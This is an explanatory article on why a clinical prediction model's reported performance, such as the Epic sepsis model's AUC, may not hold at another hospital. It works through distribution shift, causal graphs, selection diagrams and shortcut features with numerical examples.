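# Why a model's reported performance may not hold in another hospital or country

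## What a reported performance figure measures

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates how likely a patient is to have or develop a disease, using facts such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and sometimes a scan. Hospitals use these models to decide whom to examine, watch or treat first. Developers usually publish a performance figure with the model, which summarises how well its estimates matched what happened to a set of patients from particular hospitals. Hospitals differ in whom they admit, what they measure, how they treat patients and what they record, so a figure from one hospital can mislead staff at another.

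A performance claim is a statement that a model reaches a certain score for a given set of patients and sites. A site is a hospital, clinic or national health system that supplies data. Published claims often describe the patients and sites only vaguely, and readers can easily miss this.

The claim "AUC 0.85 for predicting sepsis" could describe version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the US health-records company Epic Systems. Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction that results from the body's response to an infection, and AUC is a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Epic's own tests at three sites gave AUCs between 0.83 and 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model on 227,091 hospital encounters. They found the claimed 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science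 University, but 0.82 at the University of Michigan, 0.90 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland.

Even at one site, a sepsis model's performance figure is incomplete without the definition of sepsis used. No single test detects the condition, so researchers infer it from the patient's record. Under the Sepsis-3 criteria, as Wong and colleagues applied them, a patient has sepsis if staff took a body fluid culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics within a set period, and organ function worsened around the same time. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected or treated is counted as not having it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the Epic model on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts and compared its scores with three definitions.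 For the same patients and scores, the AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the definition that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for surveillance.

The figure depends even more on whether performance is measured per hospitalisation or per hour. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated those scores both ways at three hospitals around Boston. When they gave each hospitalisation a single score, the AUC was 0.86. That score was the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. When they went through each stay hour by hour, taking the highest score of the past two hours and checking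 whether sepsis followed within the next eight, the AUC was 0.62. The hourly evaluation is closer to the conditions under which a nurse receives the alerts.

### From patient records to a score

Developers start with records that contain both the inputs (X) and the outcome (Y). They set some aside as test data and fit the model to the rest by adjusting its parameters until its predictions match the known outcomes well. Then they score the fitted model on the test data.

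Developers hold data back from training because a model can also fit chance patterns in its training records, which is called overfitting. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, show how large the effect can be. They drew samples of various sizes from a trauma trial with 20,207 patients and fitted models to predict death within 28 days, using four clinical predictors and ten variables of pure noise. A model built on all the data had an AUC of 0.815. For models built on small samples, the AUC on their own training data ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

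The test score is an average. If f is the model and ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is, the score on n test patients is

R̂ = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and as n grows, it approaches the expected value

R(P) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P(X, Y).

P(X, Y) is the joint distribution, which describes how often each combination of inputs and outcome turns up among the patients in question. The guarantee that R̂ approaches R(P) covers patients drawn from P and nobody else. (AUC is an average over pairs of patients, so its formula differs, but it depends on P in the same way.)

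### AUC, sensitivity, specificity and calibration

Suppose two patients with sepsis have scores of 40 and 12, and three patients without it have scores of 30, 8 and 5. Pairing each patient who has sepsis with each patient who doesn't gives six pairs. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in every pair except 12 against 30, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. In general, AUC is the probability that a random patient with the outcome has a higher score than a random patient without it, with ties counting half. It measures discrimination, which is how well the scores rank patients.

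Sensitivity and specificity require a threshold above which the model triggers an alert. Tuttle and colleagues used a score of 25. Per 1,000 hospitalisations, about 33 patients developed sepsis, and the model gave an alert beforehand for 20 of them, a sensitivity of 62%. Among the other 967 patients, 847 had no alert, a specificity of 87.6%, and 120 had false alerts. The positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that were correct, was therefore only about one in seven.

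Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model assigns a 10% risk to each of 100 patients, about ten of them should have the outcome. AUC does not measure this. Halving every predicted risk would make the probabilities wrong but leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two cardiovascular risk models that had almost equal AUCs on two million British patients, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham score. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold for treatment, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham would select 206.

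The Epic sepsis scores run from 0 to 100 but are not probabilities, and the same score means different things at different sites. Wong and colleagues found that, to catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have had to set its threshold at 14 and Emory at 37.

### Same hospital, later patients, another hospital

Most published figures come from internal validation, which tests a model on data from the same source as its development data. The simplest version splits the records at random, so both parts follow the same distribution P(X, Y) and share any peculiarities of the site. Developers often call the two parts independent, but Collins and colleagues call that a misnomer because both come from one dataset.

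*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a hip-fracture model trained on X-ray images. Its developers obtained an AUC of 0.78 on a random test split. When they compared fracture patients only with patients of similar age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the make and model of the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to chance. Much of the original score had come from patient characteristics and hospital routines that were associated with fractures there. The random split could not reveal this because the training and test data came from the same routines.

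A test on later patients from the same site, or temporal validation, can reveal changes over time. The scanners, the laboratory and the referral habits may have stayed much as they were, though, and the review *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* classes it as a weak form of validation. External validation in the strict sense tests a finished model on data from a site that its developers did not use. (Usage varies: Van Calster and colleagues count later patients at the same location as external too.)

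The four figures from Wong and colleagues do not quite meet that strict sense, because each health system had fine-tuned the model on its own past patients before switching it on. The AUCs therefore measure the performance of four locally adjusted versions. If anything, this makes the spread from 0.82 to 0.92 more striking, since it remained after the adjustment. Tuttle and colleagues tested the unadjusted version.

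It is tempting to answer all this with a bigger test set. Write R̂(A) for the score measured at hospital A, R(A) for the score that A would find with unlimited patients, and R(B) for the same quantity at hospital B. Then

R̂(A) − R(B) = [R̂(A) − R(A)] + [R(A) − R(B)].

The difference R̂(A) − R(A) is sampling error, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of patients. In simulations from *External validation of clinical prediction models*, going from 100 to 200 patients with the outcome reduced the average width of the confidence interval for one measure of calibration from 0.46 to 0.33, close to a factor of √2. The difference R(A) − R(B) does not depend on sample size, so adding more patients from A does not reduce it.

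Wong and colleagues' confidence intervals are only 0.01 to 0.02 wide, and no two of them overlap. A manager at MetroHealth who relied on Michigan's interval of 0.81 to 0.83 would have been wrong by about 0.1, and data from more Michigan patients would have narrowed the interval without correcting that error. Sample size still matters. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated covid-19 model on 100 patients at a time. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated frequency of the outcome ranged from about 0 to 30%. But the sample sizes they recommend are for measuring performance precisely in one target population.

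### Causal graphs

To reason about R(A) − R(B), we need to describe how a site's data arise, which a causal graph can do. Each node in the graph is a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. The arrows never form a loop.

Let infection have an arrow to fever and another to raised lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply to the tissues. Infection is then a common cause. Fever and lactate go together across all patients even though neither affects the other, and if infection is their only link, the association disappears among patients who all have an infection. The graph also splits the joint distribution into one factor per node:

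P(infection, fever, lactate) = P(infection) · P(fever | infection) · P(lactate | infection).

Each factor describes a mechanism, one step in how the data arise. If a hospital gives fever-reducing drugs on arrival, P(fever | infection) changes, which changes the joint distribution even if the other two factors stay the same. A site's causal regime is the whole set of mechanisms there, including those for admission and recording.

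Selection on a common consequence of two conditions, such as hospital admission, can create an association between them where no causal link exists. For example, a town of 1,000 people might include 100 with a severe infection and 100 with heart failure. If the conditions are independent, 10 people have both. A hospital that admits everyone with either condition would have 190 inpatients. Of the 100 with heart failure, 10 would have an infection. All 90 without heart failure would have one, because they would not have been admitted otherwise. A model fitted to the inpatient records would therefore assign a lower risk of infection to anyone with heart failure, although the two are unrelated in the town. The association would be different in a hospital with different admission rules.

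Restricting the data to admitted patients can change a model's measured performance. In data from Dutta and colleagues, the Sepsis-3 AUC was 0.89 over all encounters and 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. They do not interpret the drop causally, and part of it has a simpler explanation. Two thirds of all encounters ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. The full data therefore include many easy comparisons between patients who went home and patients with sepsis, and restricting the data to admitted patients removes those comparisons.

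### The argument in premises

The reason to doubt that a score will carry over can now be set out in steps.

1. For a given model and measure, the expected score depends on the joint distribution P(X, Y) of the patients tested.
2. P(X, Y) at a site depends on the mechanisms that produce the site's data.
3. Mechanisms differ between sites.
4. So a score from one site need not hold at another.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of the expected score. Premise 2 follows mathematically if we assume a causal graph, because the graph determines how the joint distribution splits into factors. Whether a particular graph is right for a particular hospital is a medical question, and people can disagree about it.

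Differences in outcomes alone are poor evidence for Premise 3. *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock* cites mortality from septic shock, the gravest form of sepsis, of 26.4% in Australia and over 40% in Europe. That gap could come from older patients, later treatment or a narrower diagnosis. Cases where someone has traced a single step are better evidence. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study in which 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals examined 2,407 women with ovarian tumours. The share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from 0 to about 20% depending on the clinician. A follow-up survey found that clinicians with high rates had asked more thoroughly, and that clinicians disagreed on what counted as hormonal therapy. In the Epic study, Wong and colleagues had to exclude 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan because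 no blood count was available in the first hour. They point to differences in workflow, patient volume and access to a laboratory.

The conclusion is worded "need not" because two different distributions can still yield the same score. Some changes do not affect a given measure, and others are too small to matter. Collins and colleagues report a covid-19 model whose developers left out each of nine British regions in turn, fitting the model on the other eight and testing it on the ninth. The AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77. The premises are compatible with both that result and the Epic model's range of 0.82 to 0.92, so a hospital cannot predict from them which to expect. It also has to know which mechanisms differ and whether the score depends on them.

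## What it means for two hospitals to differ in causal structure

To compare two hospitals mechanism by mechanism, we need a definition of causal regime that settles when two regimes are the same. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work with structural causal models. Such a model starts from a list of variables V₁, …, Vₙ, including any that matter but that nobody records, and gives each one a function

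Vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ),

where paᵢ are the variables with an arrow into Vᵢ and uᵢ stands for influences from outside the model. It also gives a probability distribution for the outside influences. The function and the distribution together fix P(Vᵢ | paᵢ), which is the mechanism for Vᵢ. A causal regime is the graph plus the mechanism for every variable in it, and two hospitals share a regime if the graph and all the mechanisms match. (If an outside influence acts on two variables at once, it needs a node of its own.)

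Suppose that older age raises the chance of an infection, and an infection raises lactate. If hospital B differs from hospital A only in having older patients, P(age) differs, but P(infection | age) and P(lactate | infection) are the same. B has more infections, but only because of its case mix. If instead the patients are alike but B's blood samples wait longer for analysis, which raises the lactate reading, the causal graphs have the same arrows but the mechanism for lactate differs. The graphs themselves differ if A measures lactate in everyone and B measures it only in patients whose nurse suspects an infection, because B's graph then has an arrow from the nurse's suspicion to whether a lactate value exists, which A's graph lacks.

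Whether a difference between hospitals counts as case mix depends on which variables the graph includes. If infection is more common in B than in A at every age, P(infection | age) differs, and we would call that a changed mechanism. But if we add diabetes to the graph as a cause of infection, we may find that B has more diabetic patients, which is a difference in case mix.

If an arrow exists at only one hospital, we can usually keep it in a shared graph and treat the other hospital's mechanism as one that ignores that input. Reversed arrows are harder to handle. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes two ways to label pictures of skin lesions. A biopsy result stands for the disease, which produces the lesion's appearance, so the arrow runs from label to image. A doctor's verdict of "benign" or "suspicious" comes from looking at the lesion, so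 the arrow runs from image to label. If hospital A recorded biopsy results and hospital B recorded doctors' verdicts, a shared graph would need both arrows and would contain a loop. Pearl and Bareinboim's method does not cover such cases, and *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) also requires both populations to share one graph.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Machine-learning researchers often classify differences between sites without a graph, by the part of the joint distribution that changes. The joint distribution splits in two ways:

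P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y).

Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, list four basic patterns:

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. A hospital uses a model built on younger patients for an older population.
- Concept shift: P(Y | X) changes and P(X) stays the same. A revised treatment protocol alters what happens to patients with given features.
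- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. A disease is more common at the new site but has the same symptoms.
- Anti-causal features shift: P(X | Y) changes and P(Y) stays the same. Different imaging equipment produces different pictures of the same disease.

The joint distribution P(X, Y) can be split into P(Y)P(X | Y) or P(X)P(Y | X), and a change to one factor in one split can change both factors in the other. Suppose a test detects 80% of cases of a disease and is correctly negative in 90% of people without it. At hospital A, 10% of patients have the disease, and at hospital B, 30% do. This is pure label shift, since the test works equally well at both and only P(Y) differs. But the share of positive tests, given by P(X), is 17% at A and 31% at B, and the chance that a patient with a positive test has the disease, given by P(Y | X), is 47% at A and 77% at B.

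Hospitals seldom differ in just one of these ways. Butler and colleagues think that combined shifts are "more common than not in healthcare". A single change can also produce a combined shift if X and Y have an unrecorded common cause. If that cause becomes more frequent, P(X), P(Y) and P(Y | X) can all change, even though every mechanism downstream of it works as before.

### One pattern, several causes

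The four patterns describe what has changed in the data, but a hospital that wants to repair a model also needs to know why it changed. Butler and colleagues open with a hypothetical sepsis model that is accurate at hospital A, where it was developed, and inaccurate at hospital B. The inputs x have a different distribution at B, which suggests covariate shift. The investigators therefore try the standard remedy, importance weighting, which weights each training patient by p_B(x)/p_A(x) to make the training data resemble B's patients. Performance hardly improves. The investigators then notice that the hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which would give different readings for the same patient, so the measurements need to be calibrated.

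To see why weighting fails here, suppose B's monitors give blood pressure readings that are 10 mmHg too low. A patient with a true pressure of 100 has a reading of 90 at B, and B has more readings of 90 than A does. Weighting gives more influence to A's patients with readings of 90, but their pressure really is 90, and their risk of sepsis is higher than it would be at 100. The refitted model therefore still assigns that higher risk to B's patients. Adding 10 to every reading at B solves the problem without retraining. If B's patients really did have lower blood pressure, weighting would be reasonable to try, and adding 10 would introduce an error.

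Similarly, Butler and colleagues point out that P(Y | X) can change because the mechanism for the outcome has changed, because a hidden common cause has become more or less frequent, or because of which patients are included in the data. If a new treatment has lowered the risk, the developers need new outcome data. If more of B's patients smoke and nobody recorded smoking, recording it may be enough. If the records leave out some patients, someone has to work out who is missing and why.

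The same ambiguity affects the outputs of medical imaging models. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), a change in how common a disease is and a change in how the images look can shift a model's scores in much the same way. Recalibrating the scores often corrects for a change in prevalence, but it assumes that nothing else has changed. Corrections for differences between scanners fail if the change is in prevalence.

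Specialists disagree about which pattern a new scanner belongs to. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) counts scanner differences as covariate shift, while Butler and colleagues use imaging equipment as their example of a changed P(X | Y). Castro and colleagues add a variable Z for the patient's true anatomy, which the image X measures imperfectly. They call a new scanner's effect acquisition shift, because it changes P(X | Z), the step from anatomy to image. Their version seems the most useful of the three. The claim that P(Y | X) is the same at both sites can be checked only for images that could occur at both, and if every image carries traces of its scanner, there may be no such images. Importance weighting wouldn't help then either, because A would have no images like B's to weight more heavily.

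Even a large amount of data can't always show which cause makes two populations differ. In an example from Pearl and Bareinboim, researchers want to apply the result of a Los Angeles trial to New York, where residents differ in language proficiency. Proficiency doesn't affect the treatment or the outcome, but it is related to age, which wasn't recorded in either city and may alter how people respond to the treatment. If New Yorkers are the same ages as Angelenos and just acquire the language earlier, the result applies to New York unchanged. If the cities differ in age, the result may need adjusting. The recorded data fit both explanations, so somebody has to find out whether the ages differ.

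### Where the differences come from

The most familiar differences are in who the patients are and how they came to the hospital. Butler and colleagues note that a model developed on hospital admissions may be miscalibrated in primary care, because admitted patients are usually more unwell and a general practitioner may already have filtered them by referral. Moving a model between countries tends to change several things at once. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) uses one set of skin images from clinics in the United States and another from Australia and New Zealand, and lists differences in technology, demographics, disease prevalence and season. If a model did worse on the second set, the drop alone would not show which of these differences caused it.

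Hospitals can also measure and record the same patients differently. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model trained on body mass index measured in a clinic and then used where only patients' own reports are available. Scores on the Glasgow coma scale, a rating of consciousness, can vary with the examiner. Software updates can affect computerised imaging systems while the patients stay the same. In all these cases the patient's true state has the same effect on the outcome as before, and only how that state is measured and recorded has changed. A hospital can often estimate a correction by measuring some patients both ways.

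Treatment policy causes less obvious trouble. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) discusses a model that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, which was trained on hospital patients to predict death from pneumonia. The model gave patients with asthma a lower risk because they were more likely to go directly to intensive care. But it was originally meant to help decide whom to admit, before patients had received any intensive care. A doctor who relied on it could have turned away asthmatic patients, denying them the treatment that made their predicted risk low. If the records had included intensive care, the developers could have used the risk of death given pneumonia, asthma and intensive care to make predictions under any admission policy.

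Selection determines which patients a dataset contains. Castro and colleagues observe that patients have a biopsy only if a lesion looks suspicious, so a dataset labelled with biopsy results does not represent pigmented lesions in general. They also show that selection does not change P(Y | X) if it depends only on the inputs, or P(X | Y) if it depends only on the outcome. If it depends on both, it can create false associations, like the one between heart failure and infection in the imaginary town of the previous section.

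Butler and colleagues describe a similar case in which admission creates a link between asthma and heart failure. They propose giving each patient a weight of 1/P(admitted | asthma, heart failure), so that patients of a kind the hospital rarely admits count for more. They note that this needs data on people who were not admitted. In the town it would fail altogether, because the 810 people with neither condition have an admission probability of zero, and no weighting of the admitted patients can represent them. Knowing from some other source that the two conditions are unrelated would help, and Butler and colleagues suggest this as an alternative.

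Finally, two hospitals may define the disease differently. The older Sepsis-2 criteria relied on signs of inflammation, and Sepsis-3 replaced these with signs of failing organs. A patient with pneumonia, a fever and a fast pulse but healthy organ function could have sepsis under the old criteria and not under the new ones. The inputs are the same but the label differs, so P(Y | X) changes without any change in biology or care. The spread of AUCs that Dutta and colleagues found across three definitions of sepsis is an example. New diseases cause a similar change. Covid-19 had no code of its own in the standard diagnostic classification until April 2020, and hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy for such changes except relabelling the data, which is tedious.

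A more sensitive scan can have a similar effect even when no definition changes. Suppose three patients with early-stage cancer have survival chances of 90%, 90% and 60%, and two with late-stage cancer have 40% and 30%. A better scanner shows that the cancer has spread in the patient with a 60% chance, so that patient moves to the late-stage group. Average survival rises from 80% to 90% in the early group and from 35% to 43% in the late group, although nobody's health or treatment has changed. Oncologists call this the Will Rogers phenomenon.

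### Marking the differences on a graph

Once we know roughly what differs, we can add the site to the graph as an environment node, usually drawn as a square. Its values are labels, such as "hospital A" and "hospital B", and have no probabilities. An arrow from this node to a variable means that the variable's mechanism may differ between sites. Butler and colleagues illustrate this with lung-cancer screening, which currently covers people aged 55 to 74 who have ever smoked. If a health system widened the criteria, doctors would diagnose some patients earlier, before they had lost much weight. This would change the relationship between weight loss and diagnosed cancer, so the graph needs an arrow from the screening policy to weight loss.

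Pearl and Bareinboim call a graph with such nodes a selection diagram. They draw an arrow from a square node S to a variable whenever the variable's function fᵢ, or the distribution of its outside influences, might differ between the two populations. Despite the name, the square nodes do not represent the selection of patients into a dataset. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it means that the mechanism is the same in both populations. If we drew an arrow to every variable, we would be assuming that every mechanism might differ between the hospitals, and no finding could carry over from one to the other.

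The diagrams were originally meant for the effects of treatments. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, apply them to prediction. For inputs Z and outcome Y, the conditional distribution P(Y | Z) is transportable without adjustment if

P(Y | Z, S) = P(Y | Z).

This condition means that, among patients with the same inputs, knowing which hospital they are in does not help to predict the outcome. It holds if Z blocks every path between S and Y on the graph, where a path may follow arrows in either direction. Including a variable in Z normally blocks the paths that run through it. The exception is a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path point to, such as admission in the town example. A collider blocks the path unless Z contains the collider or something it affects.

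Subbaswamy and colleagues use the example of diagnosing lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the records don't include, raises the risk of both cancer and heart disease, so doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers. Hospitals differ in how readily they do this, so the causal diagram has an arrow from S to aspirin.

If the model uses aspirin as an input, it opens the path S → aspirin ← smoking → cancer. Dropping aspirin, the variable whose mechanism differs, does not solve the problem if chest pain stays in, because S → aspirin → chest pain ← cancer is then open. At a hospital that prescribes a lot of aspirin, the absence of pain is weaker evidence against cancer. The condition holds only if the model uses none of the recorded inputs. If smoking had been recorded, a model that used smoking, aspirin and chest pain would satisfy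 the condition, because smoking blocks the first path and aspirin blocks the second.

An open path means the relationship may change, but the graph doesn't show by how much. Butler and colleagues accept that an unstable input can be worth keeping if the change is small. The conclusion that a path is blocked is only as reliable as the graph, and Butler and colleagues also warn that graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete. Some differences, such as professional norms or the way a ward organises its work, may not fit into a graph. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that comparing two populations takes more knowledge than drawing a graph for one. They complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", and argue that anyone who applies a result elsewhere is relying on assumptions about how the populations compare anyway.

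### Skin markings as a shortcut

Dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin next to a suspicious lesion, and the ink ends up in the picture. In Butler and colleagues' graph for melanoma, the disease determines how the lesion looks, and its appearance influences both the image and the doctor's decision to mark it. The environment node also has an arrow to the marking, because some doctors and institutions mark more than others. A model trained on these images can use the ink to predict melanoma. The ink is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data because of a local practice and that the model uses instead of signs of the disease itself.

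There is some evidence that this happens. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* mentions an earlier network for telling melanomas from nevi (moles). When the adjacent skin had markings, the network rated several benign nevi as more suspicious, and its specificity fell significantly.

Ink can still be informative. If a clinic's doctors mark only the lesions that worry them, a mark reflects a dermatologist's opinion, and a model that uses it will do well on a random test split from that clinic. It will do badly at a clinic where doctors mark every lesion or none. The disease and the lesions can be the same at both clinics; only the way doctors decide what to mark has changed.

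X-rays can contain similar shortcuts. In an example from Subbaswamy and colleagues, each hospital department has its own equipment and protocols, which affect the text, orientation and colouring of its X-rays. If nobody records the department, a model can learn to diagnose pneumonia partly from these features, and its predictions become unreliable in a new department. The hip-fracture model in the previous section appears to have had a similar problem.

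For the melanoma model, Butler and colleagues suggest editing the ink out of the training images, or training on images from several clinics with different marking habits. Either way, the developers have to check whether the lesions alone contain enough information for a useful model.

### Two clinics with the same patients

Treatments can act as shortcuts too. Butler and colleagues also describe a model that predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years. One of its inputs is whether the patient has been prescribed donepezil, a common drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. A conservative clinic prescribes it only to patients with advanced symptoms, so a prescription there is a sign that severe dementia is near. If another clinic prescribes it at the first symptoms, a model trained at the conservative clinic will greatly overestimate the risk for the other clinic's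 patients who take it.

In a hypothetical example, clinics A and B each have 1,000 patients, 300 with advanced symptoms and 700 with early ones. At both clinics, the risk of severe dementia is 60% for advanced patients and 10% for early ones, and a drug that both clinics prescribe has no effect on this risk. Clinic A prescribes the drug to 80% of advanced patients and 10% of early ones, while clinic B prescribes it to 20% of advanced patients and 70% of early ones.

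| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced patients with a prescription | 240 of 300 | 60 of 300 |
| Early patients with a prescription | 70 of 700 | 490 of 700 |
| Severe dementia among those with a prescription | 151 of 310 (48.7%) | 85 of 550 (15.5%) |
| Severe dementia among those without | 99 of 690 (14.3%) | 165 of 450 (36.7%) |
| AUC of a model from A that uses only the prescription | 0.70 | 0.36 |
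| AUC of a model from A that also uses severity | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The model that uses only the prescription gives a score of 48.7% to patients who have one and 14.3% to those who don't. Its AUC is therefore ½ + ½(a − b), where a is the share with a prescription among patients who develop severe dementia and b is the share among those who don't. This is ½ + ½(0.604 − 0.212) = 0.70 at A and ½ + ½(0.34 − 0.62) = 0.36 at B. The model does worse than chance at B because patients without a prescription are at higher risk there. The patients and the biology are the same at both clinics, and 250 people develop severe dementia at each. Importance weighting would not help. It could make 55% of A's patients count as treated, to match B, but the treated patients' risk would still be 48.7%.

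Adding severity as an input fixes the model, because at both clinics the risk of dementia is 60% among advanced patients and 10% among early patients, with or without a prescription. Using the prescription as an input opened the path site → prescription ← severity → dementia, and adding severity blocks it. P(Y | X) differs between the clinics when the prescription is the only input, but once severity is included, only P(X) differs, which is covariate shift. How a shift is classified can therefore depend on which columns are in the dataset, even when the clinics stay the same.

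Butler and colleagues would drop the prescription from the dementia model and rely on a blood or spinal-fluid marker of the disease, which they expect to be stable. A model in the invented example could also use severity alone, but only because the drug has no effect. Suppose instead that the drug cut advanced patients' risk from 60% to 30%. Their overall risk would then be 36% at A, where most of them take it, and 54% at B, where few do. A model from A that used only severity would underestimate the risk at B. A model that used both severity and the prescription would be right at both clinics, so dropping the prescription, the variable whose mechanism differs, would make predictions at B worse.

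The repair also depends on accurate records of severity. In the example where the drug has no effect, suppose each clinic records the wrong stage for one patient in ten, regardless of treatment. Among patients recorded as advanced, the risk at A is then 58% with a prescription and 33% without, while at B it is 36% with a prescription and 56% without. The risks differ because some patients recorded as advanced are really at an early stage, and those with a prescription are less likely to be among them at A but more likely at B.

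## Which measures of performance survive a change of patients

The two dementia clinics had the same patients but different prescribing habits. Hospitals can also have different patients but the same mechanisms of disease and care. Which measures of performance carry over in that case depends on whether the model predicts an outcome from its causes or a condition from its effects.

### Causal and anti-causal prediction

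*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) named the two directions of prediction. Causal prediction runs from cause to effect. Prognosis is usually causal, as when a doctor estimates the risk of a future heart attack from age and cholesterol. Anti-causal prediction runs from an effect back to its cause. The paper's example is a program that reads handwritten digits. The writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image, and the program infers the intention from the image. Diagnosis is usually anti-causal too, because a disease produces the symptoms.

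They assume that the mechanism P(effect | cause) contains no information about P(cause), so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. Their example is splicing, the step in which cells cut and rejoin the RNA copies of genes. Species have different genomes, but the splicing machinery may be much the same in all of them, so a model of splicing from one species has some chance of working in another. The assumption is less safe for hospitals. A hospital that treats many heart attacks may become better at treating them, and then the mechanism changes along with the patients.

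If the assumption holds, a new mix of patients produces covariate shift for a causal model, so P(Y | X) stays the same. For an anti-causal model it produces label shift. P(X | Y) stays the same, but P(Y | X), which the model is supposed to estimate, changes. At a new hospital B it becomes

P_B(Y | X) = P(X | Y) · P_B(Y) / P_B(X).

*Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) summarises the argument that models that predict effects from causes should be more robust than models that predict causes from effects. But van Amsterdam (2025), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, showed that this advantage depends on the performance measure. He defines a shift in case mix as a change in the distribution of the cause that leaves the mechanism from cause to effect unchanged.

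| | Predicting from causes | Predicting from effects |
|---|---|---|
| Typical task | Prognosis | Diagnosis |
| What differs between sites | P(X) | P(Y) |
| What stays the same | P(Y \| X) | P(X \| Y) |
| What carries over | Calibration, if it was perfect | Sensitivity, specificity and AUC |
| What can change | Sensitivity, specificity and AUC | Calibration |

(A table in the paper's appendix lists P(X) as unchanged in the causal case and P(Y) as unchanged in the anti-causal case. That contradicts the paper's own definitions and proofs, which the table above follows.)

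Sometimes a third variable causes both the input X and the outcome Y. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. If smoking is more common at one site, P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) can both differ, and neither calibration nor AUC is sure to carry over.

### A prognostic model among sicker patients

The proof for causal prediction starts from the model's error for patients with inputs x,

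ξ(x) = |f(x) − P(Y = 1 | X = x)|.

Averaging ξ over a site's patients gives a measure of miscalibration called the integrated calibration index. Since P(Y | X) is the same at hospitals A and B, ξ is the same function at both, and only the weights in the average differ. If ξ(x) = 0 for every kind of patient at A, and every kind of patient at B also occurs at A, then B's average is also zero and the model is perfectly calibrated there too.

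The condition on B's patients matters because if A treats only people under 70, a model can predict perfectly at A and still make an error of any size for someone aged 85. Schölkopf and colleagues also caution that, with finite data, a fitting method may favour a simple function that works well for the kinds of patients A sees often and badly for those it sees rarely.

The proof also requires the model's predicted risk to be correct for each combination of inputs. This is stricter than the usual agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, which a hospital could achieve by assigning every patient the hospital's average risk. That prediction would be wrong as soon as the mix of patients changed. A model that doesn't meet the stricter requirement can perform better or worse when the mix changes. If its predictions are correct for low-risk patients and ten percentage points too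 high for high-risk ones, its average error is five points when the groups are equal in size and nine points when 90% of patients are high-risk.

AUC can fall when the mix of patients changes, even if every predicted risk is still correct. For example, a model might sort patients into two groups, with predicted risks of 10% and 50% that are correct in two hospitals. Hospital A has 500 patients in each group. The high-risk group includes 250 of the 300 patients who have the outcome and 250 of the 700 who don't, so the AUC is ½ + ½(250/300 − 250/700) = 0.74. Hospital B has 900 high-risk patients and 100 low-risk ones. Its high-risk group includes 450 of the 460 patients with the outcome and 450 of the 540 without it, so the AUC is 0.57.

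A general formula explains the fall. Draw two patients at random, with true risks p and q, where p is the larger. The chance that only the first has the outcome is p(1 − q), the chance that only the second has it is q(1 − p), and the difference between these is p − q. Averaging over all pairs gives, for a model whose risks are all correct,

AUC = ½ + D / (4μ(1 − μ)),

where μ is the average risk and D is the average gap in risk between two random patients. At A, half of all pairs contain one patient from each group, so D is 0.2. At B only 18% do, and D is 0.072. B's manager might conclude from the AUC that the model is broken, when B's patients are simply more alike. The fall isn't an illusion, though. If B wants to decide whom to see first, this model really is less use there.

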